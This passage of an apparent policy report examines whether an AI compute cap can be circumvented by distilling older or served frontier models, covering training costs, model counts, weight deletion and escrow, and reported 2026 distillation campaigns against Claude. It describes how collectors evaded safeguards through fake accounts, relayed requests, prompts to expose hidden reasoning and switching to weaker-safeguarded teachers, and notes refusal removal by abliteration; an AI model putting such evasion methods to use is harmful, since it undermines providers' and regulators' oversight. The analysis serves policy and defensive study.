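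Much smaller datasets can also produce large gains. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the SWE-Gym project raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 14 points with fewer than 500 successful trajectories. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), training on 15,300 trajectories raised Qwen3-32B's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, to 24.3%. That was seven times its earlier score and close to the results of projects that used 30 times as much data.

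Carefully selecting and guiding the teacher's attempts also helps. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) used known correct fixes to steer the teacher. Students trained on 1,800 of the resulting trajectories scored up to 10.8 points higher than students trained with the usual method of keeping whichever attempts succeed.

Researchers disagree about whether so little data teaches the student a new skill or draws out one it already had from pretraining, and Pistillo and Villalobos cite work on both sides. If the data mostly draws out existing ability, a teacher within the cap might do nearly as well as one above it.

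Some developers use far more data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a set of about 430,000 trajectories, most of them from one teacher, GLM-5.2.

### What it costs

Suppose a developer has a model with 30 billion parameters and obtains 10 billion tokens from an above-cap teacher, about one and a half times what the teachers wrote for *Open-SWE-Traces*. One pass of training over those tokens takes 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is far below the MIRI draft's limit on post-training old models. It is also less than a fifth of the draft's reporting level, so the developer could make five passes without having to report anything. At the speed assumed in the draft, 16 H100s would finish one pass in about 1.3 days.

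The teacher's inference may take less or more compute than this, depending on its size. The table covers a teacher like DeepSeek-V3 and a much larger hypothetical one that uses a trillion parameters per token.

| Step | Calculation | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the student | 6 × 30 billion × 10 billion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 1.3 days |
| Generate text, 37 billion parameters in use | 2 × 37 billion × 10 billion | 7.4 × 10^20 | 13 hours |
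| Generate text, 1 trillion parameters in use | 2 × 1 trillion × 10 billion | 2 × 10^22 | 14 days |

The times for generating text are optimistic, because chips that generate one token at a time spend much of their time waiting for data from memory, and an agent must also read files and tool outputs. Generating failed attempts that are later discarded adds more time. But a developer who buys the outputs needs no hardware to generate them. With the DeepSeek-V3-sized teacher, the two steps together take 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1/1,300 of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

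Real projects are on a similar scale. *SWE-Next* (2026) collected 3,700 trajectories from two commercial models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, and trained the student on eight A100 chips, which together have about a sixth of the computing capacity that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored.

*Open-SWE-Traces* is a harder case. Ahmad and colleagues made three passes over their data, with a limit of 131,072 tokens per trajectory. Even if every trajectory had reached that limit, the simple formula would give only 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, because the student uses so few parameters per token. But the formula leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones, and Busbridge and colleagues warn that attention adds significant compute when small models process long texts. Including it could make the total several times higher, and the biggest projects of this kind might come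 close to the reporting level.

### What the student fails to learn

The student's size limits how much it can learn from the teacher. The *SWE-TRACE* method brought a 30-billion-parameter model to 63.5%, but a 4-billion-parameter model only to 38.9%. The choice of base model also matters. In *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026), training on successful attempts by the same teacher, Kimi-K2, at the same tasks brought one base model to 43.0% on SWE-bench Verified and another to 35.2%.

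A stronger agent isn't always a better teacher either. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* found a mismatch between how well a model performs and how much other models learn from its trajectories. A close connection between the teacher's actions and the feedback it gets from the computer seems to help, presumably because the student can learn why each step follows from the last. Failed attempts can be useful too. When Ahmad and colleagues kept them in the training data, the score on the multilingual test rose from 49.6% to 57.1%.

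Students also do worse on tasks that the teacher's outputs don't cover. A student trained only on Python trajectories scored 43.1% on the multilingual test, 14 points less than one trained on all nine languages. Switching a student to agent software it hadn't trained with lowered its score by 0.7 to 4.6 points. The gains were smallest, relative to the gap, on SWE-bench Pro, the hardest of the three tests. Someone who wants a broadly capable model would therefore need outputs from many kinds of work, which is one reason to collect a company's outputs on a large scale.

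Very narrow training can even damage the skill it is meant to teach. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a model for mathematics and online research, found that training only on agent trajectories made the model worse at following instructions and using its tools properly. Mixing in general examples throughout training gave better results on the agent tasks themselves.

The important unknown for a cap is how far a student's gains on one kind of task carry over to others. These experiments measured progress in mathematics, software repair and command-line work, mostly on tasks similar to the training data. They did not test whether a student that learns to repair software also gets better at breaking into computers or at designing other AI models.

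## Can models trained before the cap be withdrawn as teachers?

Models trained before the cap mostly cannot be withdrawn as teachers. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. A government can order a company to lock up or delete a closed model, but inspectors have no reliable way to confirm that every copy is gone. Text that a model has already written can also still be used as training data after the model stops running. An agreement can still restrict what people do with old models, and the cap's level and starting date determine how many of those models matter.

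### How many teachers on the first day?

MIRI estimated in mid-2025 that there were 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. These models vary widely in strength, and some are small. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, puts Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The model has only 8 billion parameters and runs on a good home computer, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Qwen3-4B comes to 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, just under the MIRI cap.

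Public information often can't settle such close cases. Epoch AI grades the figures in its model database by confidence, and even a "confident" figure may be wrong by a factor of three, while the most speculative may be wrong by a factor of 30. A regulator would need the developer's training records to tell which side of the line Qwen3-4B falls on.

Epoch AI searched for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in recent releases from companies with enough hardware, on the main leaderboards, and among the most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models. By mid-2025 it had found 33 and could not rule out another 22. At least four of the 33 have downloadable weights: Llama 3.1-405B, Nemotron-4 340B, Mistral Large 2 and Grok-2. Only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and neither had downloadable weights at the time. Eight others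 had no numerical estimate, so more than two may have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 77 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, 24 above 10^26 and two above 10^27. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 across scenarios. These forecasts may be too high, because they assume that the largest runs keep growing, but McCandlish says most of this year's Claude models stayed below 10^26.

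| Cap | Models above it, mid-2025 | With public weights | Forecast, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 | Many | No forecast |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 to 55 | At least 4 | 77 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 or more | None known | 24 to 30 |
| 10^27 FLOP | None known | None known | 2 |

The proposals span this whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which give a figure for the ban: 10^24 FLOP in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. A cap of 10^27 might begin with no above-cap teachers, and any that existed would probably be closed. At 10^24, the above-cap teachers would include some of the best open-weight models of 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both would be permitted under a 10^25 cap but would count as above-cap teachers under the MIRI draft.

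A strict cap therefore has to coexist with many teachers that nobody can withdraw. This is not an argument for a high cap, which has few teachers above it only because it lets everyone train very strong models.

### Published weights

The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett. That fits on a portable drive, and a gigabit internet connection can transfer it in a little over two hours. The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, sixteen H100s, has 1.28 terabytes of memory. It could just about hold such a model, and smaller models need far less memory.

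Copies also spread quickly. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that five of the ten most-downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were general-purpose advanced models less than a year old. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) notes that since 2023, open-weight models and the organizations making them have both grown in number faster than their closed equivalents. Governments could make Hugging Face take files down, which would inconvenience newcomers, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it and pass it on.

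Barnett considers an intermediate case in which a developer shares weights with a limited group. Authorities might then act in time to stop the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

The open-weight models that can't be recalled are also close to the best that the public can use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts their average lag behind closed models at four months for the first part of 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills as of October. Blocking access to every closed model would therefore set back a developer looking for a teacher by months, unless some closed models are much stronger than those on sale.

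### Proving that a closed model is gone

Arms control has a long record of supervised destruction. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships each navy had to scrap, and to the 1991 START treaty, which required the United States and the Soviet Union each to phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Inspectors have verified the destruction of most of the 97 declared chemical weapons factories. The MIRI draft likewise bars owners from destroying AI chips without oversight, and the technical body receives a certificate for each chip destroyed.

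Model weights are a file that can be copied, and Barnett explains why an honest developer would find it hard to prove that no copy remained. Frontier training normally runs many instances of the model on different hardware. It also saves numerous checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights at different stages, so copies accumulate across many chips and disks before the model is finished. A company that sells access to the model then puts more copies in the data centers that serve its customers.

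Tamper-proof logs of the training run would help verify that a model has been deleted, but they can't rule out a surviving copy. In a side-channel attack, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from a chip's physical behavior, such as its power use. The developer might also want to keep a secret copy, and could make one much more easily than an outsider could. Barnett concludes that verifiable deletion is an unsolved problem.

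Barnett's fallback for a dangerous model is to monitor the developer's inference and watch for attempts to move the weights. Even that may come too late if somebody copied the weights before the monitoring began, because a model that needed 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few.

Locking up closed models still has some value. A company that has declared its models risks exposure if it secretly keeps one, because its staff know what it holds and its customers would notice a familiar product under another name. It could hardly offer a hidden model openly or run it for millions of users. Using the model as a teacher is harder to detect, though, because a small unmonitored cluster can generate a large training set within days.

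### Models the public has never used

Some of the strongest teachers may not be on any list. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, according to an Axios report as summarized in Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026). The Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), came out in November and cites more than two dozen sources on worries inside the two companies.

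Epoch AI's counts leave out such models by design, since they cover only what developers have disclosed. An inspector working from a public list would not know to ask for them. Barnett warns that without better visibility, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed, and recommends mandatory reporting of capabilities, protection for whistleblowers and possibly resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

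Unreleased models are in some ways easier to contain than public ones, because outsiders have not been able to collect their outputs and fewer data centers are likely to hold copies. The Axios story also suggests that a large company would struggle to keep a strong model secret, given how many people were willing to talk to a reporter. But a company can use an unreleased model to teach its own products at any time before the cap takes effect. Those products may then spread some of the model's abilities even if the company later locks up the original.

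### Outputs that outlast their teacher

Deleting a teacher leaves its past answers in place. In 2025, Hugging Face published OpenR1-Math-220k, which contains about 220,000 mathematics problems, each with two to four worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. All the text that the two teachers wrote for *Open-SWE-Traces* takes up about 27 gigabytes, assuming roughly four bytes per token, and fits on a memory stick.

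Closed models have left such traces too. The trajectories behind *SWE-Next* came from Anthropic and OpenAI models, and shutting down those models would not delete the trajectories.

But a stored dataset is a worse teacher than a running model. It can't respond to new prompts, so a student can learn only from the responses collected before the teacher was withdrawn. It also rules out on-policy distillation, which needs the teacher to score the student's attempts. Storing the teacher's full probabilities for the 6.8 billion tokens of *Open-SWE-Traces* would take about 2,000 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and two bytes for each probability, so in practice people store the text and perhaps a few of the most likely alternatives at each step.

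Withdrawing a closed teacher would therefore end the more flexible methods for anyone without a hidden copy. Developers could still use data already saved from the teacher to train narrower skills, and some of the largest gains in the previous section came from that kind of data.

### What the post-training limit does

Scher and colleagues accept most of this in the MIRI draft. They reason that people can't feasibly be stopped from using old models, because so many have public weights, but that large modifications can feasibly be stopped. The draft therefore sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. The other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* have no comparable prohibition, though one would regulate post-training.

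The MIRI draft's limit would have blocked some real projects, including both models described in *Thomson* (2026), which were made by continuing to train existing ones. The larger took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and the smaller 1.6 × 10^23. The limit would probably also have blocked DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek made by further training DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues' rounded figures, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3 and 4 × 10^24 for R1, suggest that the further training took several times the limit.

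But changing how a model behaves can take very little computation. Before the main training, the *Thomson* team altered the values of earlier versions using 5.1 × 10^20 FLOP for the large model and 1.2 × 10^20 for the small one. The team also tried abliteration, a way of removing a model's tendency to refuse requests, which took eight chips 15 minutes. All of this work falls below the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. The limit therefore hardly affects people who want to strip out an old model's safeguards, though it does restrain those who want to make the model much more capable.

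The definitions in the draft suggest that the limit does not stop an old model from teaching a new one. The limit applies only to a process that "optimizes an AI's parameters", and a teacher answering prompts is only performing inference. A new student's first training counts as pretraining and comes under the higher limit of 10^24 FLOP. The lower limit applies only if the student is itself an old model or has already finished pretraining.

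Even then, the limit is generous. Take a student with 8 billion parameters, for which each token of training costs 48 billion FLOP:

- Without any report, it could train on about 208 billion tokens of an old model's output.
- In post-training, it could train on about 2.1 trillion.
- In pretraining, it could train on about 21 trillion.

The first figure is already 30 times the size of *Open-SWE-Traces*. A teacher the size of DeepSeek-V3 could generate that much in about 11 days on 16 H100s, at the speed assumed in the draft.

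The post-training limit does slow the improvement of the teachers themselves. An old model like DeepSeek-V3 could train on no more than about 450 billion further tokens in one run, 3% of the number used in its pretraining. That is enough to improve a particular skill, which small sets of trajectories can do, but not to repeat anything like the original training.

Other parts of the draft come closer to restricting distillation. Its list of methods used to create frontier models includes data generation, so the technical body could leave distillation from above-cap models off the list of approved techniques. The body's staff could also look for teacher outputs in the training data that developers report. Neither power covers training runs too small to require reporting.

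### Escrow, deletion or a ban on use

A stricter agreement could try to withdraw old models through escrow. A developer would hand the weights of a closed model to a trusted custodian and give up its own copies. The MIRI draft includes a small version of this for new models by letting the technical body ask for checkpoints of any run it monitors, including the final model. A similar rule could in principle cover old models.

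With both escrow and supervised deletion, the developer may have kept a copy, which is the weakness Barnett describes. Escrow looks better than deletion because if a suspicious model turns up later, inspectors can compare its weights with the copy in custody. Researchers could also study the model under supervision, and its owner could get it back if governments lifted the cap. But a vault holding the world's strongest models would be an obvious target for thieves and for whichever government controls the building. Deletion makes more sense for a model so dangerous that no custodian should have it.

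A ban on use goes further. The 2023 draft by Miotti and Wasil would prohibit even possessing a model above its ceiling. In principle, a ban on use is the only one of these remedies that covers teaching with published weights, but enforcing it means controlling inference. Barnett outlines two ways to do that: detecting forbidden kinds of work, or verifying that chips run only approved models. Either would require inspectors to find and monitor even small clusters. With a ceiling at 10^24 FLOP, a strict ban would also cover using Qwen3-8B on a home computer.

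Limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters might be less intrusive. Barnett mentions such a limit as a possible response to distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many small sites. It would also make the largest old teachers harder to run secretly, because a one-terabyte model needs roughly a terabyte of fast memory. Compressed versions and small models would still fit within the limit.

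The right remedy probably depends on the type of teacher model. For published weights, a limit on further training is about the most anyone can enforce. Closed models that people already use could stay in service under the same limit, with owners answerable for what they do with their models. For closed models that no customer depends on, escrow disrupts little and removes the teachers that would add the most.

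### Are current models safe enough to leave in use?

The permissive approach depends on Barnett's judgment that existing models are not "catastrophically dangerous". The paper defines that term to cover any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either.

There is also a political reason to leave existing models in use. As people and companies come to depend on AI, restricting it does more visible harm, and Barnett expects an agreement to be easier to accept if existing services keep running. Scher and colleagues would also leave existing models in use for this reason.

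The judgment was easier to defend when it was made in 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This makes the model a serious criminal tool, though not a catastrophic one, and anyone can now download it. If removing refusals takes 15 minutes on eight chips, as reported in *Thomson*, the safety of a published model has to be judged as though it had no safeguards.

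The argument is even harder to apply to unreleased models. If employees who work with a model doubt that it is safe to release, a treaty shouldn't presume it is safe just because it existed before the starting date. An agreement could instead allow public models to stay in use and require developers to show that any other model is safe before running it.

### What delay adds

The longer a cap is delayed, the more potential teacher models there will be above it, and the stronger they will be. Kumar and Manning forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and Epoch AI projected more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, each year of delay would multiply the best teacher's training compute by about five relative to a fixed cap.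 Capped models would then need about a year and a half longer to catch up, assuming that training efficiency triples annually.

McCandlish's disclosure raises the possibility that recent progress owes more to better algorithms than to bigger runs. If so, the old teachers' lead grows more slowly, because developers working under the cap can use most of the same algorithms. Delay would still do harm, because the models people could lawfully train would be more capable from the start.

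It also spreads abilities from closed models to open ones. Open models lag closed ones by about four months, so by next spring models with downloadable weights will be able to do much of what only closed models can do today, and neither escrow nor any other form of custody will be able to control those weights.

An agreement that waited for secure monitoring mechanisms built into chips could be less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these would take two to five years to develop. The mechanisms would verify what chips are doing, but they would not recover weights that had already spread. No one can say in advance which training run will produce a model too dangerous to leave in use, which is Scher and colleagues' main reason for stopping early. Barnett rates the subversion of chip monitoring as reversible, and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible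 to reverse. If that is right, governments should first stop adding to the stock of models and then improve the monitoring.

Announcing a cap could prompt developers to finish their largest runs, and perhaps publish the weights, before it takes effect. Barnett similarly expects that states anticipating a prohibition might stockpile chips. Negotiators could reduce the incentive to rush by agreeing to a temporary freeze on large runs when talks begin, and by applying the cap retroactively to any model finished after that date.

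## Can an above-cap model be offered to users without becoming a teacher?

A company can sell access to an above-cap model without releasing its weights, but it can't reliably stop customers from training other models on its answers. In 2026, defenses made large-scale collection slower and more expensive, but customers could still collect enough answers to teach a student model a narrow skill. Limiting access to a small group of known users seems to work better, but it leaves everyone else without the model.

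A good answer is as useful to a student model as it is to a customer. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program gets working code, often with a record of the commands the agent ran. That record is a trajectory, the same kind of data that produced the largest gains for student models. The company can refuse requests or shorten or alter its answers, but each of these also makes the product worse.

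### The campaigns of 2026

The most detailed accounts come from Anthropic, which does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is roughly one request and its answer. The report attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An above-cap model could face similar distillation attempts from the day it is offered.

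*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) describes a June letter to US senators in which Anthropic wrote that the Qwen lab at a fourth company, Alibaba, had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026), published in September, puts Alibaba's total at over 151 million between May and July, which overlaps with the earlier period. It names seven Chinese labs and gives totals for five, which add up to about 190 million exchanges. The rise since February may partly reflect better detection.

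Some of this traffic supplied more than text to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) had it filter training data, and Alibaba used it to help build environments for reinforcement learning. A grade may be only a few tokens long but can guide training on a whole answer, so the volume of collected text understates how much a served model can teach.

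Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and had saved exchanges for training. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Rules on access would therefore have to cover reselling outputs as well as opening accounts.

OpenAI and Google reported similar activity in February. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect model outputs automatically, according to The News. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, Lawfare reports.

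The accusers hold most of the evidence, and they compete with the companies they accuse. Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns using network addresses, request data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It says the request data in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. These claims are specific, but outsiders can't verify most of them.

### Washington and Beijing respond

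The White House took up the complaint in April with a memo on "industrial-scale" distillation. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as defenses improve, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. In June, the president told government agencies in a memorandum to work with companies against malicious distillation, Caixin Global (2026) reports.

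The dispute intensified in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes Kratsios as saying Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, to develop K3. The government threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* (2026).

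In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, months after R1 came out. The list may cover later versions of DeepSeek's models, or the dates may be wrong.

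None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. Alibaba, which was also accused, had not answered a request for comment from Chen and Zhang (2026). Their article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder".

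China's Ministry of Commerce has responded on the companies' behalf. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that the ministry's first reply denied any distillation from US models and argued that the practice is widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, the ministry called the accusations groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also said that American companies distill Chinese models, and at least one has. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, Fortune (2026) reports. But Kimi's weights are public, whereas the disputed campaigns used models whose owners had barred the users.

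American industry is divided too. In July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft and others, that asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorized data collection. A Chinese intellectual property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had lobbied rather than sued because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. A treaty that restricted access to above-cap teachers would have to define it.

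### How much text a student needs

Anthropic counts exchanges, while distillation projects usually count trajectories or tokens. To compare them, suppose that an exchange yields 1,000 tokens of output, which is a guess but fits the agencies' "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests". The software-repair trajectories in *Open-SWE-Traces* average about 33,000 teacher-written tokens each.

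| Campaign | Exchanges | Tokens, at 1,000 per exchange | Equivalent in trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini case | 100,000 | 0.1 billion | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek, reported in February | 150,000 | 0.15 billion | 4,600 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.4 billion | 12,000 |
| Zhipu, 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 3.4 billion | 100,000 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 12.1 billion | 370,000 |
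| MiniMax, reported in February | 13 million | 13 billion | 400,000 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 23 billion | 700,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 151 billion | 4.6 million |

SWE-Gym's gains in software repair came from fewer than 500 successful trajectories, so even the smallest campaigns in the table were large enough to teach a narrow skill, if their operators collected the right material. Anthropic's own research also found that distillation brings significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Alibaba's campaign would be about 22 times the size of *Open-SWE-Traces*. The campaign sizes are upper estimates of the new training material collected, since much of Zhipu's traffic, for example, went to cleaning data it already had.

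A compute cap would hardly restrict the training. Under the MIRI draft, a student with 8 billion parameters could train on more tokens than even Alibaba's 151 billion without a report.

Price isn't much of an obstacle either. Fable costs $50 per million output tokens, according to Fortune, so 10 billion tokens would cost $500,000, about the price of the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. Five hundred trajectories would cost about $820. An agent also reads files and tool outputs, which adds to the cost.

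### What the collectors gained

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once served on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, and that it helps them (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including the inventiveness of Chinese researchers. American companies are also exposed to hacking and to insiders who take secrets. Distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training, mostly by supplying data, but it can't reproduce a whole model. Toner said it is unclear from public information how large the benefit is.

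The NSA, CISA and FBI disagree, calling distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy rather than a supplement. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is good evidence that the companies want American outputs, but much weaker evidence of how much those outputs improved their models. The largest totals came out after Toner testified, but they don't settle that question either.

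A test of Kimi K3 somewhat supports Toner's caution. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government institutes found K3's cyber abilities significantly below those of other frontier models. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's outputs, K3 did not gain all of Fable's abilities. Part of the reason may be that Fable's safeguards restrict what it will do in cybersecurity.

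More worryingly, Anthropic reports that in its research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. This would be evidence that gains in one kind of work carry over to others, which is still an open question. Anthropic published no measurements with the finding, and it has a commercial interest in stronger rules against distillation. The K3 result suggests that any such transfer is incomplete.

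Distillation would probably matter more under a cap than it does today. A Chinese developer that loses access to Claude can still respond with a bigger training run or its own research. A cap would rule out the bigger run, and the MIRI draft would also restrict much of the research. Access to a stronger teacher would then be one of the few quick ways left to improve a model.

### Identity checks and rate limits

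The most obvious defense is to know who the customers are. Anthropic can require users to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. Earlier this year, it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the three categories fraudsters had exploited most. It has not said how many campaigns these checks stopped.

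The checks take honest users' time and require them to give up some privacy. People without acceptable documents or in excluded countries lose access, whatever they want the model for. Students and small companies bear much of the burden because the programs meant for them attracted the fraud. Even a perfect check establishes only who a customer is, and that customer can still train a model on the answers.

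Rate limits look weaker. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, more than 3,500 accounts sent nearly 3 million requests in a day, or about 850 each, and a tight limit would have reduced that. But the 5,380 accounts that carried Moonshot's relayed requests averaged only about six a day over ten days, and Xiaomi's averaged about 13. A company could not sell a product with limits that low. Stricter limits would most affect honest heavy users, such as software teams whose agents make hundreds of requests in a working day.

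The best evidence for restricting access is that Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it does not offer to the general public. Some attempts may have gone undetected, but distillation attempts on its public models involved roughly 190 million exchanges. Limiting access to a small group of vetted users also makes it practical to investigate each unusual pattern. The rules on exempt facilities should specify who belongs to such a group.

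### Finding accounts that work together

A single request rarely reveals a distillation campaign. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking for careful, well-reasoned data analysis, which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Its software looks for such repetition, along with shared payment methods and synchronized timing. Staff then try to trace the accounts to one organization so they can act against the whole network at once.

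Detection has worked, but often late. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but MiniMax had sent over 13 million requests by the time Anthropic published its report of the campaign. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic soon resumed through a second pool. At Alibaba's peak rate and 1,000 tokens per exchange, it takes about eight minutes to collect as much text as 500 trajectories contain, and a little over three days to collect 10 billion tokens. Detection can realistically prevent the larger collection, and perhaps keep a student from learning many kinds of work, but it will seldom be fast enough to prevent the smaller one.

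The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend comparing data across model developers, cloud providers and resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign. American companies already share some data, but Toner has heard that their lawyers advise them to limit sharing in case it breaks antitrust law, and wants the Justice Department to clarify what the law allows. An agreement on above-cap models could make sharing mandatory.

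Toner also warns that many defenses will flag legitimate activity. For instance, the agencies suggest watching for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, but a company that has just bought an AI agent for its programmers might do the same. Monitoring also requires the provider to keep some record of what customers write. Some businesses choose services that retain nothing, often for good confidentiality reasons, and they would have to accept some retention or do without the strongest models.

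### Hidden reasoning

Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training data because it contains the intermediate steps as well as the result, and the Chinese campaigns worked hard to obtain it. Claude now shows users a summary of its reasoning instead. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has also prevented new API accounts from changing the earlier parts of a conversation that the reasoning depends on.

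These measures work only partly. Anthropic reports that one lab tested more than 12,000 requests designed to expose Claude's full reasoning. The vast majority failed, but enough succeeded for the lab to launch a larger campaign.

Even if a provider hid all of a teacher's reasoning, much of what students can learn from would remain visible. The students in *Open-SWE-Traces* made their large gains in software repair while working without written-out reasoning. The provider can't hide an agent's commands and code, because the customer is paying for them.

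Honest users lose a way to check the model's work. If a long calculation ends in a wrong answer, a summary may leave out the step where it went wrong. Outside researchers who study whether models reason honestly also have less to examine. The restriction on editing earlier messages hinders developers who have ordinary reasons to reorganize a long conversation.

### Altered answers and refusals

A provider can also change its model's outputs so that a student model learns less from them. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. In February, Anthropic was developing safeguards meant to make outputs less useful for training without harming ordinary customers. Neither the agencies nor Anthropic has published results showing that a student trained on altered outputs performs much worse.

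This defense is limited because altered answers must still be useful to customers. Code, for example, must still work, and if it does, a student can probably still learn from it. Small changes to style or wording might not affect customers, but they also leave most of the content in place.

Mistaking an honest user for an attacker would also do more harm with altered answers than with other defenses. An honest user whose account is blocked knows it and can complain, but one who is secretly given slightly degraded answers may put faulty code into a hospital's software or rely on a bad analysis. Companies should therefore alter answers only when they already have strong evidence of a campaign, and in those cases they could usually close the account instead.

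Refusing to help with particular subjects has worked better. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to collect Fable's cyber skills ahead of its GLM-5.3 release, but gave up after Fable's safeguards degraded the attempt. Its researchers then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. GLM-5.3 later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, so a strong safeguard on one teacher did not keep the skill out of the student.

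An agreement could close that gap by setting one standard for every above-cap model offered to users. This would burden legitimate specialists, such as security researchers, whose requests resemble an attacker's, but they could apply for separate, vetted access. If Anthropic is right that dangerous abilities can carry over from unrelated training data, refusals would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

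### Keeping the weights on the server

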